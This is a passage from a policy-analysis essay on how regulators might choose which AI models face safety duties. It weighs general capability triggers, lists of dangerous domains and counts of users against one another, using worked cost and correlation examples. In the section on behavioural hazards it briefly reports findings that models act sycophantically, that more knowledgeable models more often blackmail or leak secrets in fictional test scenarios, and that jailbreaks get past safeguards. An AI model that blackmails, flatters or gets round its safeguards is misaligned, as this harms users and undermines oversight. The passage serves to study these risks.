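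Results for agents, which have to complete long tasks with tools, are more mixed. *PACE* (2026) argues that success at such tasks is in principle predictable from cheaper tests, because ordinary benchmarks already measure the skills involved, such as the planning, coding and checking needed to repair software. But *APTBench* (2025) found that scores on five general benchmarks correlated weakly with scores on agent benchmarks, and that most of the correlations were negative. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an intermediate result, a rank correlation of 0.60 between models' knowledge and their success at customer-service tasks.

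Small samples may explain some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues at first found a strong negative correlation (−0.64) between two safety benchmarks across seven models, but almost none (0.02) once they had results for 18. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A regulator that set a trigger on evidence from seven models could easily be relying on a chance correlation.

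*Agent psychometrics* (2026) fits a statistical model to agents' results on three benchmarks, then predicts their results on a fourth that was not used in the fitting. All four benchmarks concern software, so the study shows only how well predictions carry over to new tasks within one field. A proper test could use the same design with a fourth benchmark from a dangerous domain.

A gap in average scores does not show what a trigger would catch either. *FUSE* (2026), a set of tests for chemical and biological dangers, reports that general scientific proficiency overstates what models know about operational hazards. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, scored 16.8 points lower on one specialised subset than on the whole question bank. Such a gap matters for judging how dangerous a model is, but if every model lost the same number of points, their order and the trigger's coverage would stay the same.

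The third step, finding the first dangerous model, may be the hardest, because developers define the dangerous levels in words. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that a recent version of Anthropic's policy names two levels for chemical and biological weapons but, unlike earlier versions, does not specify in advance which test results would show that a model had reached them. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its high level without definitive evidence. Researchers who date the first dangerous model differently could get different answers from the same data.

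Even a perfect version of the test would be biased, because dangers get onto lists when somebody foresees or notices them, often in the most prominent models. Unlisted dangers may be the ones that least resemble ordinary abilities, and they could well correlate less with a general score.

### One trigger, a list, or either

Suppose that developers release ten models, five of them dangerous, and that the domain list contains only cyberattack and biological weapons.

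| Model | Above the general trigger? | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| A, a leading generalist | Yes | Cyberattack |
| B, a leading generalist | Yes | Unlisted |
| C and D, leading generalists | Yes | None |
| E, a coding specialist | No | Cyberattack |
| F, a protein model | No | Biological weapons |
| G, a small generalist | No | Unlisted |
| H, I and J, small generalists | No | None |

The full duties cost $1 million per model, and a test for one listed domain costs $50,000. A list can only select tested models, so under the list rule all ten need both domain tests. Under the combined rule, the four models above the general trigger owe the full duties anyway, so only the other six need the domain tests.

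| Rule | Models with full duties | Listed dangers covered | Unlisted dangers covered | Harmless models with full duties | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trigger only | A, B, C, D | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 | $4.0 million |
| List only | A, E, F | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 | $4.0 million |
| Either | A to F | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 | $6.6 million |

The list imposes full duties on no harmless model, but it costs as much as the general trigger because it requires tests on seven models that fall below its thresholds. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a real case in which Meta tested a programming model for chemical and biological dangers and found that it consistently did no better than other open models of similar ability. That result is useful, though the report adds that the tests do not cover every capability that could help an attacker. A regulator could save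 money by exempting models that plainly lack the relevant ability, but that would require a cheap measure of ability, which would be another form of general trigger.

In this example the combined rule covers the most dangers and costs the most, and whether the extra $2.6 million is worthwhile depends on E and F. How much a list adds again depends on the correlation between abilities. If a general trigger and a test for one domain each catch 10% of models, together they catch about 13% at a correlation of 0.9, 17% at 0.5 and 19% at 0, because they catch some of the same models. Adding a list therefore costs little and adds little when abilities go together, but it catches many more models that the general trigger would miss when abilities are independent.

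A rule could also require a model to exceed both thresholds before any duties apply. This rule would catch only A, and would be a poor choice unless the sole aim were to burden as few developers as possible. The tiered procedure for the EU score works somewhat like this, because one poor result at an early step ends the examination regardless of the model's other strengths.

### Hazards that depend on behaviour

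The hazard considered so far has been something a model is able to do. Several of the recent incidents came instead from how a model tends to behave, and the link between such tendencies and general capability ranges from strong to absent.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions in areas such as biology, cyberattacks and self-proliferation. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety on this measure and its rating on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, so more capable models were, if anything, very slightly safer. A trigger covering the most capable 10% of models would therefore catch no more of the worst-behaved ones than choosing 10% at random.

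Other tendencies get worse as models improve. *Safetywashing* found that sycophancy, the habit of repeating the user's own opinion back, rose with general capability (rank correlation 0.67) and equally with training compute. At that correlation, a trigger covering the most capable 10% of models would catch about 45% of the most sycophantic ones. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, fell somewhat with capability (correlations between −0.28 and −0.43). Three measures of social bias correlated only weakly with capability, some positively and some negatively. Wang and colleagues later found that more knowledgeable models were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios (−0.44 across 21 models), though they treat this result as exploratory.

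A regulator could set a separate trigger on behaviour, but behaviour also has several dimensions. Of the 18 models in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had the best score on a benchmark that measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. On another, which asks models to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, it wrongly flagged 96% of the harmless records. A weak model may also look safe on the first benchmark only because it is unable to finish the harmful tasks.

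Harm usually requires both a tendency to cause it and the ability to do so. A badly behaved model that cannot use a computer competently will not break into a company's systems. If the severe cases are those that involve both, a general trigger covers them better than its low correlation with behaviour suggests.

The duties can also be broader than the trigger. Brundage and colleagues would select systems by how close their performance is to the best, but the audits they propose extend to unintended behaviour and to social effects such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. The audits would also cover systems that a company uses only internally. An auditor could therefore find a harmful tendency in a leading model even if no trigger was designed to detect it. The audits would still miss popular models that are more than a year behind the best.

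### Reach as a criterion

A regulator can address that gap by counting users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do so. The Joint Research Centre published it in the same collection as the scoring formula. Reach means the number of people who interact directly with a model. It excludes people who only read an article that a model wrote, because including them would put nearly every internet user within reach of every major model.

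The proposal concerns harms that are small for each person and large in total. A chatbot with a political slant might slightly shift each user's views, or one that gets climate facts wrong might leave some users with misconceptions. Röttger and colleagues stress that a model needs no advanced capability to cause such harms. They think that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that these harms are almost certainly happening already, while the probability of catastrophic misuse is in dispute.

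In the inequality, reach affects L, the loss that timely detection averts. If a model harms one user in a thousand, at a cost of $1,000 each, the loss with a million users is

0.001 × 1,000,000 × $1,000 = $1 million,

and with 800 million users it is $800 million. The calculation does not depend on what the harm is, so reach is a general trigger too, and can cover unlisted hazards.

Annex XIII of the AI Act already presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding a threshold for total users, probably in the millions. Each month, any company that offers models to more than several thousand people would report how many users sent each model more than a minimum number of requests. The regulator would add up the figures for each model, since many companies may offer the same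 one.

Most companies probably track these numbers already, but the count would be imperfect. A business that uses a model through a programming interface may pass it on to thousands of people, so that business would have to report its own users. Some people would be counted twice. Surveys could not replace the reports, because most users do not know which version of a model they are using. Nobody outside the companies knows how many models have millions of European users, so Röttger and colleagues would collect reports for several months before setting the thresholds. For the same reason, nobody can yet say how much such a trigger would add to N.

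Most of the duties in the draft Code that Röttger and colleagues examined were general enough to cover political bias, but the duties would still need some adjustment, since protecting a model's weights from theft does nothing about bias. They acknowledge that the wider scope could distract from the dangers of the most advanced models, strain the regulator's staff, and make the rules more contentious where people see bias as a political matter.

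A trigger based on reach also comes too late for some hazards, because a regulator only learns how many users a model has after its release. It would have missed the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, which had no outside users. It is better suited to problems such as emotional dependence.

### A hazard with no scale of its own

If abilities vary independently, general triggers lose much of their value. With the invented figures, a correlation of 0.3 gives a benefit of $22 million for $30 million in costs. For known dangers, the right remedy is to set a threshold for each dimension instead of using one overall score. A test of cyber ability will nearly always identify models with dangerous hacking abilities better than an average that includes law and biology.

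A threshold needs a scale, and no scale exists for a hazard that nobody has identified. A list of hazards covers none of the models with an unlisted hazard, except those that are also dangerous in a listed way, while even a general trigger with no correlation with the hazard covers a tenth of them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of research priorities, notes that current tests cannot rule out even a specified harmful capability. Measuring more dimensions reduces the number left unmeasured, but never to zero. Evidence that capability has many dimensions therefore counts against relying on a general score, but it also counts against relying on a list, because it makes a dangerous ability outside every existing test more likely.

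A regulator that does not know the correlation can still estimate coverage. If correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 seem equally likely, the average coverage is

(0.10 + 0.32 + 0.69) / 3 = 0.37,

which is worth $37 million and just covers the cost of $30 million. The estimate is fragile. Someone who rules out 0.9 gets an average of 0.21, and the trigger fails.

A regulator could also set thresholds on several ordinary abilities and catch any model that is outstanding in at least one. Suppose an unlisted hazard has a correlation of 0.5 with the overall score but 0.8 with programming. The top 10% of models overall would include 32% of the dangerous ones, and the top 10% of programmers would include 56%. Such a rule would also have caught the coding specialist that the EU formula missed. Its drawback is the number of models. If four abilities were completely independent, the share of models in the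 top tenth for at least one of them would be

1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 0.34,

or about 103 of 300 models. At $1 million each, they would cost more than the $100 million that even perfect coverage is worth in this example. At $200,000 each, the invented price of a first stage with some open-ended testing, they would cost about $21 million, and the rule would pay if the testing still revealed enough.
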